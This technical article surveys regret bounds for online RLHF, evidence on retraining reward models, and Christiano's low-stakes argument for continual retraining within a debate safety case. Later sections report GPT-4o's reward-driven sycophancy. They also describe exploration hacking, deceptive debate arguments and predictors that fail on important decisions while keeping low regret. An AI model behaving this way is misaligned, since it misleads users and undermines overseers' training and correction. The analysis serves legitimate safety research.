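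Wu and colleagues show that this works without optimism. In each round of their algorithm, people compare a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and the learner refits and adopts the best penalised policy for the fit. Because the penalty caps any response's gain in probability at a factor of e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy's own responses cover everything the learner might write. The regret is at most of order

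e^(1/β) D ln(NT/δ)

This does not contradict the need for exploration that Xie and colleagues proved, because e^(1/β) is about 3 × 10^43 when β = 0.01.

A large β makes the regret bound small but also lowers the reward of the policy the learner is compared with. The factor e^(1/β), which weakens the bound, also measures how much the policy can improve on the reference. If the best response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy writes the best one 1% of the time, then the best penalised policy at β = 1 writes it 2.7% of the time. A learner with no penalised regret could therefore still earn an average reward of only 0.027. For the best penalised policy to write the best response 90% of the time, β must be about 0.15, which makes e^(1/β) about 891.

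Other penalties also give fast rates. In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap to the Nash policy is at most proportional to the squared estimation error for any strongly convex penalty. Such a penalty curves upward at least as much as some parabola. In their model, the chance of preferring one response to another is a function of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the responses' feature vectors and swapping them reverses the sign. The model allows cyclic preferences. For example, three responses with feature vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane can each beat the next 70% of the time.

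Greedy updates have regret at most of order d⁴(ln T)²/(βC_min), where d is the number of features and C_min measures how well the available responses cover the feature space. With 4,096 features, d⁴ is 2.8 × 10^14. A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. Its regret bound depends on the rank of Θ instead of d, but it grows as √T and depends more strongly on C_min.

### Bounded regret for the best response

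In April 2026, Kang proved that the total regret of greedy updating stays bounded as T grows if the best response beats every alternative by a fixed margin. This regret includes only the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model ranks first, while the policy continues to sample at random to collect data.

The margin ensures that any model with the wrong top response on enough prompts to matter has a log loss that exceeds the true model's by at least a fixed amount. The chance of still fitting such a model falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the expected losses add up to a finite total. The bound can be enormous because it grows as e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward after centring. With B = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 2 × 10^17.

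Near-ties show why the regret bound depends on the margin between responses. Suppose response A is better than response B by a margin Δ, and the learner compares them once per round and picks whichever has won more often. For small Δ, it makes about 2/Δ² wrong picks over an unlimited run. Each wrong pick adds Δ to the regret, so the total is about 2/Δ, or 20 when Δ = 0.1 and 2,000 when Δ = 0.001. The total is finite for each Δ, but no single constant bounds it for every Δ. This matters more for the theorem than for users, because individual mistakes between near-equal responses do little harm.

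The theorem also requires every function in the fitted class to have the margin, which rules out most classes with continuously adjustable weights. A gradual change from a function that ranks A first to one that ranks B first must pass through a tie. If the class contains no near-ties, all functions connected by gradual changes must rank the same response first for almost every prompt, which leaves nothing to learn about the best response to those prompts. Rounding the weights makes the class finite and can restore a margin, but the margin may be tiny.

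Kang's simulation does not meet the condition either, as Kang acknowledges, because its class includes a function that ties all six responses. The true reward did have a margin of at least 0.27 on every prompt, because Kang searched for a problem with that property and used the 47th candidate. Total regret levelled off after about 100 of the 200 rounds.

The table compares the results, leaving out constants and most logarithms. R is the reward range.

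| Result | Preferences | Responses compared | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* | Any known class | Greedy policy and enhancer | Within ε after D² ln N/ε² comparisons |
| Xie and colleagues | Bradley-Terry | Optimistic policy and reference | Shortfall of R e^(2R) √(C ln N/T) |
| Chen and colleagues | Bradley-Terry, linear probabilities | Optimistic policy and improving opponent | Within ε after dR⁷ ln N/ε² comparisons |
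| Li and Yan | Bradley-Terry, no prompts | Current and previous policies | Regret of T^((β+1)/(β+2)), polynomial factors |
| Jia | Bradley-Terry, linear rewards | Exploring policy and previous policy | Regret of κd√T |
| Wu and colleagues | Bradley-Terry or any known class | Greedy policy and reference | Penalised regret of e^(1/β) D ln(NT) |
| Lee and colleagues | Bilinear, cycles allowed | Greedy policy | Penalised regret of d⁴(ln T)²/(βC_min) |
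| Kang | Bradley-Terry, uniform margin | Two responses from greedy policy | Bounded regret for the top response |

### Low regret with an inaccurate reward model

All these theorems guarantee that the learner's choices lose little true reward, on average over the run or for at least one policy in it, but they do not guarantee an accurate reward model on responses the policy never produces. Suppose A has a true reward of 1 and C has a true reward of −3. Once the highest plausible estimate of C's reward is below 1, an optimistic learner need not try C again, and its fitted reward for C can stay at 0 forever. This error does not reduce the policy's true reward. But if developers later use the same reward model to train a policy that often produces C, or to screen another system's outputs, the regret bound does not cover the error.

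The shared proof bounds errors on the next batch through the total squared error on the next comparisons. For a linear head with ten 16-bit weights and 10 million comparisons, the bound on the average squared error in predicted probability is of order 0.003. This is an average over the run, so the error on the last batch could be much larger. The bound depends on realisability and a small eluder dimension.

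### Fine-tuned language models and misspecification

A fine-tuned language model violates several of the assumptions. For a large network, ln N is as unmanageable as in the finite-class bound, D may be exponentially large, and gradient descent may miss the best fit. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the XPO objective is non-convex even for policies that are linear in fixed features, and expect it to become harder to optimise as β shrinks. Probability ratios are also extreme. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* cites an average ratio above e^25 (about 7 × 10^10) between a trained policy and its starting point in experiments by Bai and colleagues.

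Practical algorithms also differ from the ones in the proofs. The experiments in the same paper replaced the enhancer with the best of four sampled responses, because nobody could compute a large network's uncertainty exactly. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li and colleagues prove that one common exploration bonus has no effect on the policy under a KL penalty. The bonus favours reward functions under which the best policy has a high penalised value. Adding a constant to every score raises this value without changing the fit to the data or the policy. Li and Yan's algorithm avoids the problem by measuring rewards relative to a baseline policy.

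It is unclear how badly realisability fails. The general-preference paper cites evidence that people's choices can be cyclic, and the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley-Terry reward models. That accuracy is weak evidence, since labellers agree with one another only about 73% of the time. The paper also compares a Bradley-Terry model with a model that reads both responses together, both trained from the same 8-billion-parameter network and data. The model that reads both responses scored 94.8% on reasoning, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry model, but the two were within 2 points of each other on the other three categories. Judging answers to reasoning problems by correctness should not produce cycles, so the gain probably comes from seeing both responses at once.

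When realisability fails, regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose answers can be short, medium or long, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and the learner fits a reward that is linear in length. Every linear reward ranks the short or the long answer first, or ties all three. The learner therefore incurs a regret of 1 in every round, however much data it collects, unless it breaks a tie in favour of the medium answer.

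In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) bound the error in a non-linear reward model's parameters. The bound assumes realisability and independent data. They note that without realisability a learner can find only an approximately optimal solution. The bound also requires the comparisons to be informative about every direction in parameter space, which is impossible with fewer comparisons than parameters.

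The shared proof gives a rough estimate of how much a small misfit increases the regret bound. If the best function in the class predicts every preference probability to within ξ, the squared errors on past comparisons can total about ln N + ξ²T, which adds a term of order ξ√D per round to the bound. After 100,000 comparisons with ξ = 0.01, this term is about 0.15 for a linear head with ten features. With 4,096 features it is about 1.9, which exceeds the reward range of 1.

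## What happens when reward models are retrained on new feedback

A regret bound limits the total loss of a learner that predicts each label before training on it. When developers retrain a reward model in rounds, the closest measurement is next-batch accuracy, which is how often each model ranks new comparisons correctly before any model trains on them. Nie and colleagues' March 2026 report on CharacterFlywheel, Meta's process for improving its social chat models, includes enough figures to calculate this accuracy.

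### Next-batch accuracy in a production system

Meta's annotators picked the more engaging of two responses. For static chats, they read an existing conversation and compared two final responses. For interactive chats, they talked to the chat model and compared two responses at every turn. As new batches arrived, the developers trained new 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward models on all the data collected so far. They tested four of these models on four batches from late 2024. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with next-batch accuracies in bold.

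| Chats | Latest training data | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 23 September | 72.5 | **57.2** | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| Static | 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | **55.7** | 55.5 |
| Static | 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | **61.9** |
| Static | 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |
| Interactive | 23 September | 60.8 | **50.3** | 50.0 | 51.3 |
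| Interactive | 18 October | 63.4 | 64.4 | **51.0** | 52.1 |
| Interactive | 18 November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | **54.6** |
| Interactive | 29 December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

On static chats, the first three models averaged 72.4% accuracy on the newest batch in their training data and 58.3% on the next batch. On interactive chats, they averaged 62.7% and 52.0%, so their accuracy on the next batch was barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

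Nie and colleagues do not describe how they held out the test examples for this table, but they say that they kept the user conversations for offline evaluation completely separate from those for training. An accuracy of about 72% would also be low for such a large network on examples it had trained on. If some training examples did get into the tests, the figures for the newest training batch are too high. The next-batch figures do not have this problem, because those comparisons arrived after training.

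Retraining in rounds follows the same order as the online game, with a whole batch in place of one comparison, so the learner's loss for each round is its average log loss on the next batch. Accuracy is only a rough guide to that loss. Suppose the September model always gave a probability of 72.5% to the static response it preferred, which would match its accuracy on its own batch. Its log loss would be 0.59 nats on that batch and 0.74 nats on the October batch, where it was right 57.2% of the time. Giving every response a probability of 50% would do better on the October batch, with a log loss of 0.69 nats.

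Regret also depends on how well the best fixed model would have done in hindsight. The December model was trained on all four batches, so it can serve as a rough substitute for that model. On static chats, its accuracy on the October, November and December batches was 16.3, 19.7 and 12.3 points higher than the next-batch accuracies. On interactive chats, the differences were 12.8, 13.8 and 12.3 points. The regret was therefore about 16 ranking errors per 100 comparisons on static chats and 13 on interactive ones.

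Three rounds are too few to show whether regret per comparison was falling or to contradict a regret bound. If each round counts as one step, the gradient-descent bound for the earlier linear head is still 5.8 nats per comparison after three steps.

### Why the next batch was hard to predict

Retraining did not reduce the reward models' accuracy on earlier feedback. Accuracy on the September static batch was 72.5% for the September model and 74.2% for the December model. This is unsurprising, since each model trained on all the earlier data. A single model could predict all four batches with about 74% accuracy, so the batches did not contradict one another. The low next-batch accuracies therefore came from what each model had not yet learned, not from people reversing their preferences.

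Retraining on newer data did not reliably improve accuracy on later batches. Adding the October comparisons greatly improved accuracy on the October static batch but left accuracy on the November batch at about 56%. Adding the November comparisons helped the next batch somewhat more, raising accuracy on the December batch from 55.5% to 61.9%. This resembles the earlier example of overrated clusters, in which retraining corrects each error only after it occurs, without preventing the next one.

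It is unclear what changed between batches. Meta released one new version of the chat model between each pair of successive batches, so the policy's responses had changed. The product had also changed. For example, the version released on 30 September automatically determined when to add an image to a conversation. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contained fairly distinct preferences, even though they kept the annotation guidelines mostly the same.

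The way Meta built the comparisons suggests another explanation, which the report does not test. Meta took some responses from a pool of chat models and produced others by prompting a model to rewrite a response. If annotators tended to prefer one source in a given batch, a reward model could score well on that batch by recognising the source's style. This would not help on a later batch with a different mix of sources.

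### A release that scored well and did worse

Next-batch accuracy does not measure what happens when a policy trains against the reward model. In the earlier example, version 12 of Meta's chat model had a reward-model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 5.6%). On conversations from Meta's internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%.

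Nie and colleagues see the disagreement between the two win rates as a sign of overfitting and now recommend keeping the reward model's win rate below 65%. The evidence for that limit is weak, because two versions exceeded it and still raised engagement depth. Version 11 raised it by 18.2% with a win rate of 66.5% on user traffic, and version 14 raised it by 11.2% with a win rate of 68.1%. Only one of the eight releases clearly failed, which is too few failures to determine where a safe limit lies.

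Engagement was the target throughout. Annotators chose the more engaging response, and the live tests measured how much people used the product. Even a reward model with no regret would only predict which response the annotators found more engaging. Its predictions would be no evidence that the response was true or good for the user.

The policy's responses can also change for reasons unrelated to the reward model. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could not reward them. The policy's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversation history, whose style the policy tends to copy.

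### Newer data or more data

Retraining usually uses more comparisons as well as newer ones, so an improvement could come from the amount of data alone. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic separated the two effects using two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained comparisons of responses from early models. In the other, about a third of the comparisons came from early models, a third from best-of-n sampling and a third from policies that Anthropic had updated in roughly weekly rounds. They trained a reward model and then a policy on each dataset, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed dataset. This is good evidence that comparisons of newer and better responses are more useful, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

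However, weekly retraining did not make the reward model's scores reliable. The policies improved during training, but their ratings from crowdworkers did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of this mismatch to the change in the policy's responses. They also report the final reward model's accuracy on each of the three data sources, but that model had trained on data from all three, so these figures do not measure next-batch accuracy.

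In a live experiment, Meta compared two chat models trained from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth. Only the policy's training prompts differed, so the experiment shows that matching the current prompt distribution matters but does not test whether retraining the reward model helps.

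Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and updated models more directly in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained a language model to compare two responses, write a critique and state a preference. A second model, called MetaRM, scored the critiques by predicting how closely they would match one written by a person. The critic thus acted as the policy and MetaRM as the reward model.

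The accuracy of a frozen MetaRM gradually declined as the critic trained. A version that Wang and colleagues updated at every step started at a similar accuracy and remained accurate. The prompts and human critiques stayed the same, so the decline came from changes in the critic's writing rather than new topics or changing preferences. But the experiment measures how well a model scores critiques, not ordinary responses. Fresh labels were also unusually easy to obtain, because another language model could compare each new critique with the existing human one.

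### Four rounds of simulated retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to track the true reward over four rounds of the usual RLHF loop. The trained reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, they labelled 1,000 new comparisons with the gold model, trained a reward model from the same starting weights, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

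They measured the policy's gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one, which they ran with four.

In the first round, the policy over-optimised badly, and its gold score became negative once its KL divergence from the initial policy exceeded about 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data in later rounds: all the comparisons so far, a fixed-size sample from every round, or only the latest comparisons. For this test, they restarted the policy from its initial weights each round. By the fourth round, all three methods kept the gold score positive even at high divergences.

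Using all the data worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the data had four times as many comparisons as the others, so its advantage may come from the amount of data. The version that kept only the latest comparisons is a better test of whether newer data helps, because it always had 1,000 comparisons. It did much better in the fourth round than in the first, which suggests that comparisons of the latest policy's outputs are more useful than comparisons of the initial policy's, though this was the version with only four seeds.

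The gains may be smaller for developers who start with more data. In Gao and colleagues' single-round experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons in the first round therefore has unusually large room for improvement.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or using the lowest score. With 70 million parameters, these methods were not clearly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million, averaging the scores or using the lowest one came close to the results from training on all the data.

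Most configurations improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The experiment does not show why improvement slowed. The policies may have been close to the best possible for their size, or the reward models may have been too small to represent the gold model's preferences. In the second case, realisability fails, and further rounds might never remove the remaining error.

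Wolf and colleagues also put the reward model's scores and the gold scores on a common scale and measured the distance between their distributions. The distance first shrank as the policy approached the kind of responses in the reward model's training data, then grew as the policy moved beyond them. This happened in every round, most sharply in the first. The pattern fits the theory of coverage, in which the reward model's errors matter more as the policy leaves the training data. However, the measure compares only overall distributions, so the two sets of scores could be distributed similarly and still disagree about individual responses.

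### Policies that did not recover

Retraining the reward model does not necessarily fix a policy that has already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. A policy that restarted from its initial weights each round, with the same method of choosing data, improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves little for further training to select from.

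They also tried starting each round at a point between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights. Policies trained this way improved steadily on average, but the runs with the most severe over-optimisation still failed to recover. The method worked better with the larger reward model.

The regret proofs do not account for this problem because they assume exact optimisation in every round, regardless of the previous policy. Restarting from the initial policy and training the reward model on all past comparisons is the closest practical version of the algorithms in those proofs, and it was also the most reliable configuration in the experiments. However, each restart discards the previous policy's training.

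Wolf and colleagues also point out that their loop generally fails the sensitivity condition in the convergence theorem for performative prediction. With β = 0.0001, increasing the reward difference between two responses by 0.001 multiplies the ideal policy's odds between them by about 22,000.

Gold scores are closer to policy regret than to prediction regret, but calculating policy regret also requires the gold score of the best possible policy, which nobody knows. The results show that retraining can reduce over-optimisation substantially, but four rounds are too few to establish a rate.

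### Updating after every 64 comparisons

Asghari and colleagues tested much more frequent updates on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a policy trained once on 200,000. They measured performance by the policy's win rate against the original model on 1,000 new prompts.

That method combined frequent updates with deliberate exploration. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicted which response in each pair would be preferred. The algorithm then selected the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most and had it labelled. A simpler version with frequent updates but random pairs did much better than training once, but worse than the version with exploration.

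According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though the reward model was updated frequently with labels on the current policy's outputs. A lower learning rate delayed the collapse but reduced performance.

A small change to the policy update prevented the collapse. Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. The original update raises A's probability with a strength of 0.2 and lowers B's with the same strength. The new update adds a small positive number to both signals, +0.2 and −0.2. If that number were 0.05, the update would raise A's probability with a strength of 0.25 and lower B's with a strength of 0.15. This may help because lowering the probability of sampled responses can shift probability to responses that nobody has examined, and the new update lowers it less. The fix changed how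 the policy was trained, which suggests that errors in the reward model were not the only cause of the collapse.

The labels came from a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The simulated preferences satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption by construction and never changed, whereas real people may have cyclic preferences or change their minds. The experiment therefore could not test how well the method works when these assumptions fail. The simulation did not guarantee realisability, however, because a 9-billion-parameter reward model may be unable to reproduce the simulator's scores.

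Asghari and colleagues measured about a tenfold gain in label efficiency from their method. They project that with a million labels it would match a policy trained once on a billion, a 1,000-fold gain. This projection extends curves fitted to the measured win rates. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts, so the curve for the policy trained once has to extend about 5,000 times beyond the data.

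Their set-up would suit measuring prediction regret. With 200,000 labels there are 3,125 updates, and the log loss on each batch of 64 just before the update is the online learner's loss. Training another model on the whole sequence afterwards would give an approximate comparator. However, the published curves show win rates, and we cannot tell from a rising win rate how fast prediction regret grows.

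### Retraining without new human labels

Human comparisons are expensive, so some researchers use the policy and reward model to generate training data for each other. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, began with a policy and a reward model of 8 billion parameters each. They first trained the policy on pairs of its own responses, ranked by the reward model. They then paired responses from the updated policy with responses from the old one, labelled the new response in each pair as better, and retrained the reward model on these pairs.

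The reward model's average score on RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0. Nearly all of this gain came from reasoning, where its score rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while its score on ordinary chat fell slightly. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following with GPT-4 as the judge, the policy's win rate rose by 31.0 points to 54.1% after correcting for response length, compared with 47.2% for repeated training with a fixed reward model. GPT-4 also tended to prefer the responses that the retrained reward models selected from the new policy's outputs, which is some evidence that the reward models are accurate on those outputs.

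This method's labels are reliable only if the policy has improved. If the policy has instead learned to pad its answers because the reward model overrates length, the method labels the padded answers as better, and retraining strengthens the error. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the current reward model strongly prefers the old response, and stop if the new policy's win rate falls below 60%. But both checks rely on the same reward model, so neither would catch a padded answer that it overrates. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimisation may occur if the process continues indefinitely.

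A regret bound for this method would be hard to interpret because the reward model could have low regret on labels its own policy helped produce while becoming worse at predicting what people prefer. The good results depend on the policy having actually improved over the few updates the experiments covered.

### Learning from users' ratings

User ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but they do not always measure the quality of a response. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and rarely gave one for a useful clarifying question. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore gave higher scores to long answers than to questions. After version 12, Meta's developers used such models only to help select training examples, not as a direct reward.

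OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

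In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI released the model after offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried it in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time and gave more weight to the positive results.

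OpenAI has not published the accuracy of the reward signal, so it is unclear whether the reward model failed to predict users' ratings. The positive live tests suggest that it may have predicted them fairly well. If so, a better generalisation guarantee would not have helped, because a more accurate model of those ratings would have rewarded flattery at least as strongly.

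## A safety argument that relies on continual retraining

An AI system that behaves well on its training data may behave badly on new inputs. In April 2021 Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, argued that developers can largely set this worry aside when no single decision matters much, because they can keep retraining the system on the inputs it receives in use. The argument depends on a regret bound that Christiano admitted is unproved for neural networks.

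### The low-stakes argument

The argument has four premises:

1. *Low stakes.* No small set of decisions matters much. In particular, the system cannot cause irreversible harm or interfere with its own training before developers have time to collect new data and retrain it.
2. *Retraining on the decisions that arise.* Developers train on the cases the system meets in use, so they do not have to anticipate the difficult ones.
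3. *A correct objective.* The training signal favours the decisions that really are better.
4. *A regret bound.* The system's total shortfall relative to an aligned model, one of similar ability that decides as people would want, grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

If all four conditions hold, the system may do badly for a while whenever its inputs change, but the total loss from adapting is small compared with the value of the whole run.

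The formal version has to deal with decisions that change later situations. Let U_t(y) be the total value that people can expect if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Suppose an aligned model would achieve a value of 100 over the whole run. After the system's first decision, an aligned successor could expect 99.5 in total, after its second decision still 99.5, and after its third and last 98.9. The three decisions cost 0.5, 0 and 0.6, which add up to the full shortfall of 1.1. In general,

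shortfall = Σ [U_t(aligned output) − U_t(actual output)]

This sum has the form of a regret, with one term per decision. Each term includes any damage the decision does to later situations. The sum therefore avoids a weakness of the earlier results for self-generated data, which evaluate the alternative model only in situations that the learner created.

However, the training signal must then include that damage too. An annotator comparing two chat responses doesn't estimate their effects on everything that follows. Christiano notes that the better decision may depend on facts nobody will learn for years, so he aims only to match the aligned model in expectation, given what people currently believe.

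### The size of the gap

Two quantities determine how large the shortfall can be. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can cost. The second, k, is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the result of a given one. Over T decisions, Christiano's target is a shortfall of order

ρk√T

The total at stake is ρT, so the shortfall as a fraction of the total is k/√T. With ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, and ignoring constants, the target allows the system to lose the entire total over a million decisions and 10% of it over 100 million.

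For convex losses, developers could do much better than this target. The earlier method for delayed feedback, which runs k learners in rotation, gives regret of order ρ√(kT). The table shows the target and this bound as shares of the total at stake.

| Decisions | Target, ρk√T | Rotation, ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 10^8 | 10% | 0.32% |
| 10^10 | 1% | 0.03% |

Latency is therefore less of an obstacle than the formula suggests, at least where the convex theory applies. The size of ρ is a bigger problem, because it depends on the worst decision rather than a typical one. If one decision among 100 million could cause a loss of 10,000 and each of the others at most 1, then ρ is 10,000 and the target allows a shortfall about 1,000 times the total possible loss.

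A deployment can be unsafe as a whole even if each decision has low stakes. Christiano gives the example of a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand the steps, the situation can still get steadily worse.

### Two replies about neural networks

Christiano accepts that the √T bound for gradient descent is hard to extend to neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but he gives two reasons to expect something similar in practice.

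One argument is that regret against the best *learnable* model would be enough, because developers lose nothing by missing a set of weights that no training method can find.

This reply depends on what "learnable" means. In the earlier one-weight example, gradient descent gets stuck at a bad weight from one starting point but finds the best weight from another. If "learnable" means that training can reach the model from the current weights, the stuck learner has almost no regret, but its predictions may still be bad. If it means that training can reach the model from some reasonable starting point, low regret would be a useful guarantee, but the stuck learner does not have low regret.

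The same thing can happen in larger systems. Wolf and colleagues found in their experiments that restarting from the initial weights led to better policies that continued training did not reach. Developers can restart training every time, but a full restart takes longer than a small update and so increases k.

Christiano's other reply is that poor optimisation hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so developers who insist on an aligned system would fall no further behind the optimum than those who do not. This argument is about competition between developers, and it gives no bound on the harm that a badly optimised system can do.

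Honesty and deception may also not be equally hard to learn. In its 2025 research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute gives an example from debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner. In some debate games, a dishonest system can quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an honest opponent would need an infeasible amount of computation to find. Honesty is much harder to learn than deception in those games. Reward models may face a milder version of the problem, since length and formatting are easier to detect than correctness.

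Christiano partly anticipates this objection. In his view, any satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that explanation would provide most of what the regret bound requires. But the bound then depends on solving another open problem.

The argument compares the system with an aligned version of its current self, which changes as the system learns. If this comparator keeps changing at a steady rate, the earlier bound for moving comparators does not guarantee that regret per decision shrinks to zero. Christiano suggests comparing the system with the best systematic modification of itself, or with a single aligned model as capable as the system at the end of training. The second comparator is fixed, but it is a high standard for the system's early decisions, and Christiano expects a bound against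 it to be somewhat harder to get.

In 2021 Christiano knew of no experiments that contradicted the expected bound and was prepared to change his view if any appeared. Since then, frequent updates have worked well for Asghari and colleagues, but Meta's retrained reward models predicted new batches poorly. Neither result shows how regret grows over a long run.

### Errors on the next questions

Even a proven regret bound would not limit the number of errors on the next few questions. Christiano discussed this in the comments on a summary of his research agenda, before he made the low-stakes argument.

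The commenter first suggested using up the regret during training. If total regret has a fixed upper bound, a system that has already made nearly all the mistakes the bound allows can make few more after deployment. Christiano replied that this was not feasible, because developers would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make.

The commenter then pointed out that if a system's regret is 1,000 errors below the bound, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating the bound. Christiano agreed, but said the bound was meant to apply to average performance. Someone who needs a good result could run the task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of the total training.

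For the linear head described earlier, the bound permits about 3,160 nats of regret over 100,000 comparisons. If the head has accumulated only 1,000 nats of regret near the end of the run, the bound still permits more than 200 consecutive predictions with the maximum loss of 10 nats.

This objection does not defeat the argument in a low-stakes setting, because a thousand consecutive errors add at most 1,000ρ to the shortfall, and the formula for the shortfall already includes them. The objection does show that the bound cannot guarantee performance in a particular week of deployment, or on a decision that people can make only once.

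The commenter's last point was that the remaining errors might come after deployment, when the system works much faster than people can provide feedback. Developers would then have to slow the system down or go without enough oversight. Christiano accepted that the remaining regret could occur at any time. He added that this is true of any machine learning system, although an unaligned one can get new training data from the world instead of from people. In the low-stakes formula, slow feedback means a large k.

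The errors may also fall on the most important questions. Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a predictor that does as well as any human on average, as its guarantee requires, but is much better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. This advantage can offset complete failure on the important predictions. For example, a reward model that beats its comparator by 0.05 nats on each of 100,000 routine comparisons has a total advantage of 5,000 nats, so it could make about 500 predictions with a loss of 10 nats each and still have no regret.

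Christiano considers this behaviour very unnatural and proposes a stronger guarantee to rule it out. The comparison class would include simple modifications of the predictor, such as a person who consults it but relies on ordinary judgement for important decisions. A predictor that failed on those decisions would have regret against that person. This helps when important decisions are common. But if regret over T decisions is bounded by √T, the predictor could still fail on 10,000 decisions out of 100 million, and those might be all the important ones.

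### Continual retraining in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the low-stakes argument in a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and returns a research paper. Developers then reset the data centre.

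The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above a slightly larger value, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim relies on continual retraining. Debates evaluate every answer and action during deployment, and developers retrain the system every k steps with the same reward as before. As evidence, Buhl and colleagues ask developers to show that they have configured this process correctly, with updates that are frequent enough to prevent large departures from the trained behaviour and that reach every copy of the model.

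This evidence would show that retraining takes place, but not that it works. That depends on whether gradient descent finds a good model for each new set of cases, which Christiano assumes without proof. Under their first claim, Buhl and colleagues note that training might stop at a local minimum and say they have no good evidence against this. The same could happen in any later round of retraining.

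In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training cannot reinforce them. Retraining on the decisions that arise does not help with decisions the model never makes. The safety case therefore requires evidence that the model is not passing up much reward in this way, and nobody yet knows how to get that evidence reliably.

The third claim is also stronger than a regret bound. A regret bound limits the average over a run, but the fourth claim requires a limit on the number of bad actions within one research period. Suppose there are 1,000 periods of 1,000 actions each, 0.1% of all actions are bad (1,000 in total), and ten bad actions in the same period cause an unacceptable outcome. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more in a given period is about one in nine million. But the 1,000 bad actions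 could also be concentrated in 100 periods, with ten in each, at the same average rate.

UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open research problems, acknowledges that online training gives only an average-case regret bound and that single errors can still occur. One of the open problems is how to keep the error rate at ε during deployment.

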